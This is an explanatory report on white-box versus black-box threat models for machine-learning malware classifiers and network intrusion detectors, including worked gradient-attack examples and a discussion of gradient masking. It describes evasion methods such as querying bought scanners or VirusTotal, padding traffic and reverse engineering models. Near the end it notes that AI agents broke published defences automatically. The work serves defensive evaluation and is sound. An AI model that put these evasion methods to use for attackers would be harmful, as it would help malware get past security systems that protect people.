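# White-box threat models in cyber security: how much they tell us about malware and network classifiers

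## How malware and network classifiers work, and what an attacker may know about them

A malware classifier labels files as malicious or harmless. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) inspects traffic between machines and raises alerts about possible threats. Both used to depend on signatures, which are patterns that analysts write by hand to match known threats. Many products now also use machine learning. A model learns from labelled examples to distinguish harmful files or traffic from harmless ones, and can then flag threats that have no signature yet. It also makes mistakes, and some attackers profit from them, such as ransomware authors, who earn nothing from a program that the victim's antivirus product stops.

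Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to cause such mistakes. The field developed largely through work on image recognition, where the usual test is "white-box", meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that white-box attacks are less valuable in security, because attackers there usually know very little about the classifier's architecture. Judging that claim requires understanding how the classifiers work and what information the standard attacks need.

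### Malware classifiers

A static classifier judges a file without running it. A common public example is EMBER, a set of features for Windows programs that dates from 2018 and that, as *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) notes, many academic studies use as a benchmark. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, brought it up to date. Their extraction program opens a file and writes down measurements: its size, how often each byte value occurs, the fields of its header, details of its digital signature, matches for 76 strings or string patterns that may hint at what the program does. Another 88 entries record errors and warnings that come up while parsing the file, since malicious files are often malformed. The result is a list of 2,568 numbers, and the model works only from that list. (Researchers call the space of such lists the feature space, and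 the real files or traffic behind them the problem space.)

The list then goes to a LightGBM model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees into one score. The classifier flags a file as malicious if its score is above a chosen threshold. Joyce and colleagues trained theirs on 2.6 million files from 52 weeks and tested it on about 600,000 from the next 12. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of benign files, it caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. At that rate, a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get 10,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues say many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that developers often set the threshold conservatively to limit false alarms, which lets an attacker's file score higher without being flagged.

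A well-known weakness of static analysis is that malware can encrypt or compress its contents and unpack them only when it runs, so the measurements describe the packed file rather than the code hidden inside. A dynamic classifier therefore runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and records what it does. The most prominent features are the program's API calls (requests to other software for a service) and above all its system calls (requests to the operating system). A program must make system calls to write a file or open a connection, which is why Rosenberg and colleagues consider them harder to disguise without breaking the program.

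Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a sample record in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*. The program calls LdrGetProcedureAddress, and the arguments show that it is looking up the location of another function, CryptDeriveKey, in a Windows library. They encoded the call's name as 32 numbers, each kind of text argument (file paths, library names, registry keys, web addresses) as 16, and memory addresses as 20, then fed the sequence to neural networks. The networks often relied on memory addresses and similar values, which are a poor basis for detecting malware because they change from one run to the next.

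Much simpler designs also work to a degree. In *Malware Detection based on API calls*, Reiser and Granitzer (2025) ignored the order of the calls and still reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms) above 85% on a dataset of more than 300,000 samples. No dynamic classifier can use behaviour that didn't happen while it was recording. Sandbox runs are typically short (*Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization*, 2026), and some malware acts only under specific conditions.

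### Network intrusion detection

Early NIDS read the contents of packets, the small units in which data travels. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that modern systems mostly work from summaries, because encryption now hides much of that content, and privacy rules and traffic volume limit inspection of the rest. Each summary describes a flow, which Wu et al. (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, define as a sequence of packets with the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. CICFlowMeter, the open-source tool that most researchers use, groups the packets of both directions together and computes 80 statistics per flow.

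Some of these are clearly useful for detecting attacks. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists lopsided packet counts between the two directions, which often point to scanning or flooding, and the gaps between packets, which differ between automated attacks and human activity. Summaries leave out detail and are sometimes slow to arrive. Depending on the configuration, a flow record may appear only after the connection has closed, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025).

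In a typical installation, the border router forwards incoming traffic to the NIDS, software computes the features, the model labels each flow, and a human analyst receives alerts about the suspicious ones. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes systems that an organisation runs itself from those it buys from a vendor. When an organisation runs its own system, its staff can inspect the model, the features and the training data. When it buys one, even the customer gets only the alerts and has little or no idea what model produces them.

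An attacker sees even less. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call a system "invisible" when ordinary users cannot tell whether, when or why it has reacted to them. Someone probing a network may find a connection blocked an hour later and not know whether the model, a hand-written rule or an analyst blocked it. Traffic that matches a known signature may never reach the model at all.

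### Evasion and the basic attack

An evasion attack alters a malicious input at the time of use so that the classifier labels it benign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, by adding samples or changing labels, so that the model learns the wrong patterns. A single attack can do both when a system keeps learning from live traffic, because the system learns from a successful evasion that such traffic is legitimate. Rosenberg and colleagues classify this as evasion because the poisoning is usually a by-product. The debate over white-box testing in security is mostly about evasion.

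An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Image researchers often add that the change must be too small to notice. Goodfellow, who coined the term, dropped that condition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). It makes little sense for malware because nobody looks at the bytes, though the altered file must still work.

Write x for the list of feature values, f(x) for the label, and r for the attacker's change. The basic problem is then to find the smallest change that alters the label:

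minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and x + r ∈ D

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change by some chosen measure, and D is the set of permitted inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, posed a version of this problem for images in which the attacker also picks the new label and D contains every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For malware, D should contain only lists that belong to a working malicious program, and that set is much harder to write down.

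Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), fixed a maximum distance from the original sample and pushed the score as far towards benign as that distance allowed, rather than looking for the smallest change that would evade detection. They did this because a defender can catch a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold. They tested the attack on malicious PDF files, so gradient attacks on security data are as old as those on images.

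The gradient is the direction and rate at which a model's output changes as each input value changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for an attack that takes a single step:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, y))

The loss measures how badly the model does on input x with true label y. The attacker changes x to increase this loss, which training reduces. The attacker moves every feature by the same amount ε, using only the sign of its entry in the gradient to choose the direction.

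An invented malware classifier uses two features scaled from 0 to 1. The first, x₁, measures how random the file's bytes look, and the second, x₂, measures how many ordinary Windows functions it imports. The score is g = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, and a positive score means malicious. A file at (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is classified as malicious. The gradient of the usual logistic loss at that point is about (−1.13, +0.76), and its signs are (−1, +1). For ε = 0.15, the attack moves the file to (0.45, 0.55), where it scores 1.35 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −0.25 and is classified as benign. If the attacker had raised both features by 0.15 instead, the score would have risen to 0.65.

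Each step lowers this score by 5ε, where 5 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so any ε above 0.1 is enough to cross the boundary. Which change is smallest depends on the distance measure. By straight-line distance, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.115, +0.077), which moves the feature with the heavier weight further.

The effect grows with the number of features, because many tiny changes add up. If a linear model had 2,568 features and the same average weight and starting score, changes of less than one ten-thousandth per feature would alter its classification. In an experiment on handwritten 3s and 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a linear model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

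The step is exact for a linear model but approximate for a neural network, so later attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps and pull the input back within the permitted distance after each one. A decision tree's score changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives no direction for changing the input. EMBER's LightGBM classifier is built from decision trees.

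### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted actions. That knowledge can include the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained weights, and whatever the classifier returns when the attacker submits an input. Biggio and colleagues had already made such a list. Most authors reduce it to three words, which this report uses as follows.

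| Term | Knowledge of the model's inside | What the target returns |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and learned parameters | Irrelevant: the attacker can compute any output and any gradient |
| Gray-box | A part, usually which features the classifier uses | Varies, and needs stating each time |
| Black-box with scores | None | A number for each input |
| Black-box with labels | None | "Malicious" or "benign" |
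| Black-box without queries | None | Nothing |

Black-box attackers differ a great deal. One who sees scores can measure the gradient by experiment. On the invented classifier, moving x₁ up to 0.7 gives a score of 0.8 and moving it down to 0.5 gives 0.2. Dividing the difference in scores, 0.6, by the distance moved, 0.2, gives the weight, 3. This method takes two queries per feature, or 5,136 for a single gradient over a feature list as long as EMBER's. Recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

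An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from a small change to an input unless it crosses the decision boundary, so they must first search for that boundary. An attacker who cannot query the classifier at all can only attack another model and hope for transfer, meaning that the same input also fools the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) calls this the most challenging setting and gives the example of a malware author who cannot query the victim's classifier.

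Other authors use these terms differently. NIST calls an attacker who sees only scores black-box, Rosenberg and colleagues call the same attacker gray-box, and *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* calls it white-box. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a black-box attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure.

Papers also differ on whether a "white-box" attacker knows about the defence. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) criticised papers that claimed white-box security against attackers who did not know a defence was in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) listed the things an attacker might know rather than redefining the terms again. This is probably the better practice, because two papers that each report a "black-box" success rate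 may describe attackers with little in common.

White-box testing became the default in image research partly because it was easy. Developers publish high-performing image models, so anyone can download one and compute its gradients. Suya and colleagues doubt that this is also true in security-critical fields. Image datasets are public too, whereas Joyce and colleagues could release features and labels for their 3.2 million files but not the files themselves.

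An attacker can also change any pixel to any valid colour and still have a picture, while swapping one system call for another may change what a program does or crash it. Goodfellow called the attack that makes small changes to an image a "toy game", good for basic research because it is clear and hard, and did not regard it as a model of real-world security. It still spread into security research. The 2022 review by Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 63% of those papers focused on computer vision.

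## The case that white-box tests say little, because attackers rarely know the classifier

Rosenberg and colleagues think the threat model matters far more in security than elsewhere, and they make their remark about white-box attacks while explaining why security needs its own way of classifying attacks. They claim in half a sentence that attackers know little about the architecture, and they give no data on how often attackers do know it.

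Fuller arguments come from work on network intrusion detection. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese et al., 2021) examines what an intruder could learn or control. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews attacks published since 2022 and finds that most still assume too powerful an attacker.

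Apruzzese and colleagues warn that defenders may spend money defending against unrealistic attacks while neglecting worse problems, and that the number of attack papers could convince them that every NIDS based on machine learning is unreliable. elShehaby and Matrawy add that research on impractical attacks leads to expensive defences that real systems may not need.

### How Rosenberg and colleagues classify attacks

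Their survey describes each attack by seven characteristics, grouped by the stage at which they come into play.

| Stage | Characteristic | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker's knowledge | Black-box, gray-box, white-box, or "transparent-box" (white-box plus knowledge of the defences) |
| Threat model | Training set access | None, read, add samples, modify samples |
| Attack type | Attacker's goals | Extract private information, cause wrong classifications, or make the system unavailable |
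| Attack type | Targeted phase | Training, or use of the trained model |
| Attack type | Attack's targeting | Any wrong label, one chosen label, or a wrong label only for inputs that carry a trigger |
| Features | Perturbed features | For example, header fields of a Windows program, or statistics about packets |
| Output | Attack's output | A list of altered feature values, or a working sample such as a file that runs |

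The threat model here consists only of the attacker's knowledge and access to the training set, because the attacker has these before the attack begins. An attacker can have one without the other. Someone who can read the training data can train a similar model without ever seeing the original, and someone who steals the model may get no data with it.

Rosenberg and colleagues grade published attacks with a plus or a minus on five points: whether the attacker's knowledge is reasonable, whether the attack produces a working sample, whether it succeeds more than 90% of the time, whether the data resemble those in real use, and whether the features do. A purely white-box attack always gets a minus for knowledge, because they consider it unreasonable in security to assume an attacker knows that much.

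For example, Kreuk and colleagues (2018) used gradients to choose bytes to add to malicious Windows programs. The survey gives this attack a plus on every criterion except knowledge. Suciu and colleagues (2018) adapted it to need only the classifier's decisions, and their version gets a plus on all five criteria. The survey also praises a white-box attack on an Android malware classifier by Grosse and colleagues (2017) for its methodical treatment of features that are either present or absent, but calls the white-box assumption unrealistic in many real-life scenarios.

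The minus follows automatically from the label, so it is not evidence that white-box knowledge is rare. The label itself can also be doubtful. Rosenberg and colleagues list an attack by Ibitoye and colleagues (2019) on two neural networks as gray-box, but Apruzzese and colleagues say it assumes full knowledge of the features and the model. The second description seems more accurate, because the attack's methods include PGD, which needs gradients.

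### What an intruder could get from a NIDS

Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to spread further undetected. They ask how much "power", meaning knowledge or control, this attacker has over five elements of the network intrusion detection system (NIDS): its training data, detection model, feature set, use as an oracle, and the depth at which the attacker can manipulate its input.

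An attacker who could read the training data could build a similar detector, and write access would let them poison the model. If the organisation trains its own model, the data are on its network, but probably on a machine with strict access rules or in a segment that the compromised machine can't reach. If a vendor trained the model, the attacker would also have to break into the vendor's network. Vendors have good reason to guard their data, because anyone who broke in could then attack every customer.

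If a system retrains on live traffic, an attacker could poison it less directly, by sending traffic that may end up among the training samples. Apruzzese and colleagues call this unfeasible for attackers who can't check which samples the system used. That seems too strong, because the poisoning might still work even though the attacker couldn't rely on it.

Attack papers often assume that the attacker has extensive access to training data. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a poisoning attack by Li and colleagues (2018) that cut detectors' accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. The attacker could read the whole training set and add to it, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider unrealistic. A botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues (2023) needed no queries to the target, but it assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that anyone could collect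 that much labelled traffic by listening in from infected machines.

A white-box attacker is assumed to know the detection model, which runs on a machine that requires administrator rights and accepts connections from only a few others, so controlling an ordinary laptop doesn't give access to it. An intruder might reach that machine by moving through the network, but Apruzzese and colleagues say they would still have to inspect the source code, which a commercial product may hide and an in-house team may keep elsewhere. This last point is less convincing, because the learned parameters have to be available wherever the model runs, and an attacker who can extract them along with the architecture can compute gradients without readable source code.

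The exact feature set is about as hard to find out as the model. Stored training data may not reveal it, because an organisation can keep raw packets and compute the features just before training. Some features are easier to guess, because every NIDS works from packets or summaries of them, so feature sets overlap. An experienced attacker can assume, for example, that connection duration matters and vary it. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore think that most attackers would know some of the features and hardly any would know all of them.

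elShehaby and Matrawy are more sceptical about guessing. The target may not use the features that the attacker expects, and it may process them in unknown ways before the model receives them. A defender can also deliberately select features that are hard to alter through real traffic. They object, too, to papers that call an attack black-box while giving the attacker the target's feature list.

In this literature, an oracle is a classifier that the attacker can query for answers. A NIDS makes a poor oracle because the queries are suspicious traffic and the NIDS is rarely the only defence on the network. A burst of odd connections can set off even a simple statistical alarm. Spreading them over days or weeks makes this less likely, but it also makes the operation more expensive and gives the defenders more time to notice.

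The classifier's answers also go to an administrator's console, so the attacker learns from them only if the staff respond in a way the attacker can see. Measuring a single gradient over CICFlowMeter's 80 statistics would take 160 queries, and each would have to return a score.

Apruzzese and colleagues allow three exceptions:

- Some networks automatically block the traffic that their NIDS flags, so an attacker can see which connections get through. Such arrangements are common, but the attacker has to know that the blocking depends on the NIDS and applies to the traffic in question.
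- An attacker might get into the NIDS's logs or console. This is unlikely, as only its administrator has access.
- If the organisation uses a commercial NIDS, the attacker can buy the same product and query it in private without limit. They would have to find out which product the target uses, pay for it and build a network that resembles the target's, so only skilled and highly motivated attackers are likely to try.

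elShehaby and Matrawy discuss one more possibility, which is to infer the NIDS's behaviour from side effects such as response times, dropped packets and processor load. Ennaji and colleagues (2025) proposed an attack of this kind. The signals also vary with network load and hardware, and the attacker has to watch them for a long time, which increases the risk of discovery. Reading the processor load of a NIDS would also seem to require some access to its machine.

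Manipulation depth describes whether the attacker alters the traffic or the feature values computed from it. An intruder can make a compromised machine pause between packets so that its connections last longer. They could change the recorded duration directly only if they controlled the software that computes the features, which is part of the NIDS.

In this analysis, the most realistic attacker alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback, and has seen neither the model nor its training data. Someone of average skill could do this with few resources. Apruzzese and colleagues say the other attacks take resources that will discourage most people from trying, not that they are impossible.

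Published research has mostly studied less realistic attackers. Of the 39 attack scenarios that Apruzzese and colleagues tabulated from papers up to March 2021, 18 assume full knowledge of the model. Another 7 allow unlimited queries, and 5 allow tens or hundreds. Only one scenario, from Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019), matches the most realistic attacker in every respect. They knew only some of the classifiers' features, but by modifying packet contents they reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

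Wu and colleagues (2019) also altered real traffic but let their attacker see the detector's output. They evaded a botnet detector in almost 80% of cases with a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues think so few queries would probably not prompt an investigation. But they rate the attack as less feasible than Aiken and Scott-Hayward's, because the attacker could see the output only with a bought copy of the detector or on a network that blocks flagged traffic.

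Attackers who don't know the model can still do harm, since a detector that misses 30% of malicious traffic has a serious problem. elShehaby and Matrawy say that adversarial attacks can harm a NIDS. They regard blind changes, such as padding packets with random bytes, as the most practical method, although the padding sometimes makes malicious traffic easier to detect. They object that most papers measure the harm done by attackers that defenders are unlikely to meet.

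### Attackers who already control the detector

An attacker could also get white-box knowledge by breaking into the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues think researchers can ignore this case, because a rational attacker who has taken over the NIDS could reach their goals more directly and reliably without adversarial examples, for instance by turning off the alerts. elShehaby and Matrawy argue similarly about attackers who take over a NIDS in order to query it. With that much access, these attackers could try changes until one worked, without computing gradients, and the problem would no longer be one of machine learning.

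This argument is good for attackers who can change the defender's system, but weaker for those who can only read parts of it. A backup or a developer's computer may hold a copy of the model, and a thief who finds it learns the parameters without being able to switch anything off. Even someone with full control might prefer evasion if the staff would notice that their NIDS had stopped producing alerts.

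The argument doesn't apply when attackers buy their own copy of the classifier. Suppose a criminal group buys a commercial network intrusion detection system (NIDS), extracts the model and computes gradients on its own computers. The group now has white-box knowledge but no control over the victim's installation, so it still needs adversarial examples to evade detection there.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that an attacker might buy a copy of a commercial product to query. They call power over the product's detection model unrealistic, arguing that the attacker would have to modify the detector running at the target. But they had defined this power as knowledge of the trained model, which an attacker can gain without modifying anything.

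A better reason to doubt that attackers know the classifier is that a buyer may be unable to extract the model from the product. elShehaby and Matrawy also point out that customers set up the same product differently, so the attacker's copy may not match the target's, and frequent retraining could make accurate knowledge out of date. But these difficulties vary by product, so they can't rule out white-box attackers in general as the argument about control was meant to do. Even without gradients, trial and error on a bought copy is still an evasion attack against a model.

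### Malware scanners are easier to obtain

Much of this reasoning depends on where the detector runs. Apruzzese and colleagues contrast the typical NIDS with a phishing detector that Google built into its Chrome browser, which ran on the user's computer. Liang and colleagues (2016) couldn't read the detector's code, but they could create web pages, open them in the browser and see whether a warning appeared, as often as they liked. They worked out the detector's algorithm, parameters and most important features, then disguised a page so that its maliciousness score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

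Apruzzese and colleagues blame the detector's location, saying a similar attack would have been harder against a model on a remote, controlled server. The case also weakens their point about source code in commercial products, since people learned how Chrome's detector worked even though its code was hidden.

Many malware scanners are exposed in the same way. An attacker can buy one, install it on a spare computer and test files against it before the victim sees anything. The verdict appears on the attacker's own screen, so neither of the obstacles to querying a NIDS applies. The attacker also doesn't have to imitate the victim's network, because a static classifier measures only the file, and the same version of the scanner should give the same result on both computers. A private test of a NIDS is less reliable because flow statistics depend partly on how other machines respond.

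Attackers may not have to buy the scanner to test malware against it. Rosenberg and colleagues recount that Anderson and colleagues (2018) uploaded altered malware to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many vendors' products, and 65 products scanned it.

Vendors can bring back some of the obstacles by running the classifier on their own servers. Rosenberg and colleagues note that an attacker may then have to pay for every query, and that the service may stop answering a computer that sends too many. Attackers' access therefore varies from scanner to scanner, and no single judgement about it covers all malware classifiers.

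An attacker who can query their own copy of a scanner may still not know whether it uses a neural network or decision trees, so Rosenberg and colleagues could be right that most attackers know little about the architecture. But they also write that reverse engineering of traditional anti-malware software is "a fundamental part of a malware developer's modus operandi". They suggest that an attacker who stole the model from a security product might learn enough to mount white-box attacks instead of black-box ones.

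They also concede more directly that, although white-box knowledge is rarely available in real-world cases, an attacker can gain it from the inside or by reverse engineering the model in an earlier stage of the attack. They say white-box attacks are sometimes ten times as efficient as black-box ones, which gives a determined attacker a reason to seek that knowledge.

The premise is therefore much stronger for a NIDS than for a scanner on customers' computers. An intruder in a network has to get past several barriers before they can begin to study the NIDS. For a scanner, the main barrier is the work of reverse engineering it, and one group could do that work and sell the results to others. Malware authors may rarely do this work themselves, but more of them could end up using the results.

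In the survey by Rosenberg and colleagues, white-box testing was more common for network intrusion detectors than for malware classifiers, even though attackers find the network detectors harder to inspect. White-box attacks make up 4 of the survey's 9 entries on network intrusion detection and only 3 of its 17 on malware.

Some researchers who criticise white-box assumptions still use them in their tests. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call white-box access to a deployed NIDS "highly unrealistic", yet they gave their simulated attacker full knowledge of the model and direct control over its features. They tested about 2,200 configurations to see whether a small neural network could resist gradient attacks without any added defence. They chose such a strong attacker deliberately, reasoning that a design that withstood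 it would be at least as useful against a weaker one.

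## The case for white-box testing as the worst case a defence must survive

elShehaby and Matrawy's reason for choosing such a strong attacker is also the main argument for white-box testing in general. Its supporters can accept that few attackers know the classifier, since they want to know how a defence does against the worst attacker it could meet, however rare.

Some supporters of white-box testing work in security. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and advised researchers to focus on white-box attacks where possible. It found that more than half of the papers had at least partly inappropriate threat models, but by this it meant that they ignored attacks on the machine learning, not that they assumed the wrong attacker.

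### What a classifier could keep secret

That advice cites Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883, when the main aim was to send secret messages by telegraph. One rule is that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that, in the modern form of the principle, security must depend only on the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else as public. The key should also be easy to change.

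What would count as a classifier's key is less obvious. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a legitimate secret must be one that the defender can easily replace after a leak and that attackers can't learn about by querying the system.

The learned parameters, the natural candidate, meet neither condition well. A vendor can retrain a model, but the new one may well make the same mistakes. In Goodfellow's example, two linear models trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s learned similar weights, and so would have similar adversarial examples. Attackers can also use a model's outputs to train a copy of it, as *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes.

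Randomness is a better candidate for the key. If a classifier draws a new random number for each input, attackers may know how it draws the numbers without knowing the next one. Adding the same secret number to every output would not work, because an attacker could find it by comparing the outputs with the expected ones. EMBER's decision trees use no randomness when they label a file, so by this standard the classifier has no key and would have to be secure against someone who knew everything about it.

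Kerckhoffs's principle is a demanding standard for classifiers. NIST points out that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with formal security proofs, and that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. If every available classifier fails the standard, it doesn't help a company choose between them. The principle is a good reason not to depend on secrecy, but secrecy that only slows attackers down may still be worth having.

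Supporters of the principle also disagree about how far to take it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that in any compelling threat model, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. An intruder facing a NIDS may have none of this knowledge or access. Carlini and colleagues are more flexible. They want defences meant for security to be tested against a realistic adversary, and they accept that a spam detector whose attackers can't reach the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car. But they consider it unreasonable to assume the method of defence will stay secret, even from a black-box attacker.

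### Who moves first

Goodfellow also argues that it matters which side commits first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. His example is the text CAPTCHA, a distorted word that a website shows to keep out automated programs. The website is the attacker here because it is trying to fool a neural network, and it commits first. Neural networks have been able to read such words since 2013. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and look for whatever it gets wrong. Goodfellow calls this the main reason adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem.

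Antivirus vendors usually release a classifier first, and malware authors then write files to get past it. White-box tests follow this order, because an attacker can't know the parameters until the defender has fixed them. A test on a collection of old malware reverses the order, since the files were written before the classifier was released. A white-box result describes a vendor's exposure until it releases an update.

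However, the fact that the attacker moves after the defender doesn't determine how much we should assume the attacker knows. Someone who buys a scanner and tries out files on it also moves second, without seeing any of its parameters. The argument is a good reason not to test with a fixed set of attacks, but it supports testing against black-box attackers who adapt to the defence as much as it supports testing against white-box ones.

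Attackers who move second can also exploit very rare mistakes. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who ran a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker who deliberately searches for the failure may find it, and can then send the same input repeatedly.

### What a white-box result implies

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Suppose a white-box attacker and a black-box attacker can make the same changes to an input. The white-box attacker has a copy of the model and can run any query on it themselves, so they can carry out every black-box attack as well as attacks that need the model's parameters.

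Write R(a) for robust accuracy under attack a, B for the set of black-box attacks, and W for the set of white-box attacks. B is contained in W, so

min R(a) over all a in W ≤ min R(a) over all a in B

In words, robust accuracy against the best white-box attack is at most robust accuracy against the best black-box attack.

Suppose a classifier detects 95 of 100 unaltered malicious files. If it still detects 80 after the best white-box attack, it will detect at least 80 after any black-box attack that makes the same kinds of change. This guarantee is valuable because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But if the classifier detects only 10 after the best white-box attack, it could detect anywhere from 10 to 95 after the best black-box attack, so we can learn very little from a bad white-box result about the danger from attackers who don't know the model.

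A white-box test may not even rank two classifiers correctly. Suppose a second classifier still detects 30 files after the best white-box attack, more than the first does. The best black-box attack might leave the second detecting 50 files and the first detecting 70. A company that expects only black-box attackers would choose the wrong classifier if it relied on the white-box test. The objection from Rosenberg and colleagues is therefore much stronger when classifiers fail white-box tests than when they pass.

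The usual definition of worst-case loss doesn't mention knowledge at all. Carlini and colleagues write it as

average over (x, y) of [ max Loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here x is the original input, y is its true label, x′ is an altered version of x, and D measures the distance between x and x′. The maximum corresponds to the most damaging permitted input, whether or not anyone could find it. A white-box attacker with unlimited computing power could always find that input, but real tests have to approximate the maximum.

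NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), says that white-box attacks make very strong assumptions, and that the main reason to analyse them is to test systems against worst-case adversaries and evaluate defences. It calls black-box attacks the most practical. For gray-box attackers, who fall between the two, NIST singles out knowledge of the features as important in cyber security. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly thought most attackers on a NIDS would know some of the features.

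### Tests that use a weak attack

The inequality is about the best white-box attack, but a tester can only run the attacks they have. If those attacks are weak, the classifier will look more robust than it is. Goodfellow notes that this is why published figures for accuracy under attack are usually upper bounds.

The invented malware classifier from earlier computed the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, where a positive score means malicious. Suppose it now rounds both features to one decimal place first. At (0.6, 0.4), a tiny change to either feature doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the file unchanged. A tester who ran only that attack would report that rounding had stopped it. But if the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.16 each, to (0.44, 0.56), the classifier rounds them to (0.4, 0.6) and gives a benign score of −0.5. A black-box attacker who sees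 scores could find the right direction by trying changes of 0.1.

Out of 100 files, such a defence might still detect 80 under a gradient attack, 55 under a black-box attack and 30 under the best white-box attack. Anyone who took the 80 as a guarantee against black-box attackers would overestimate detection by at least 25 files.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides useful gradients but leaves the decision boundary as easy to cross as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, using only the changes permitted under each paper's threat model.

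One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. But a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made on a different model, reduced accuracy to 67%. A transfer attack can't beat the best white-box attack, so the white-box test must have been too weak. When the 2018 study used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at nearly 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

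Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said an attack over many more random choices would be computationally impossible. The 2018 study reduced accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over the random choices. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training.

These results are the main historical reason reviewers expect strong white-box tests. They also support running black-box attacks alongside white-box ones, since a black-box attack exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend attacks that use no gradients and attacks transferred from a similar model, and they treat it as a warning sign if either beats the white-box attack. Other warning signs are an attack that does worse with more steps and one that still fails when it can change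 the input without limit.

### Adaptive testing since 2018

In an adaptive attack, the tester learns how a particular defence works and then designs the attack for it. Carlini and colleagues think results against attackers who are unaware of the defence are of very limited use. NIST also asks for strong adaptive attacks, noting that more powerful attacks have often broken published defences.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They tested whether AI agents could break such defences automatically. Of 211 papers on image defences with public code, they could run the code from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The best agent broke 21% of these real defences, and another broke 75% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. Those scores date from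 March 2025, so current agents would probably do much better. If so, vendors could run adaptive tests far more cheaply, but so could attackers who obtained a model.

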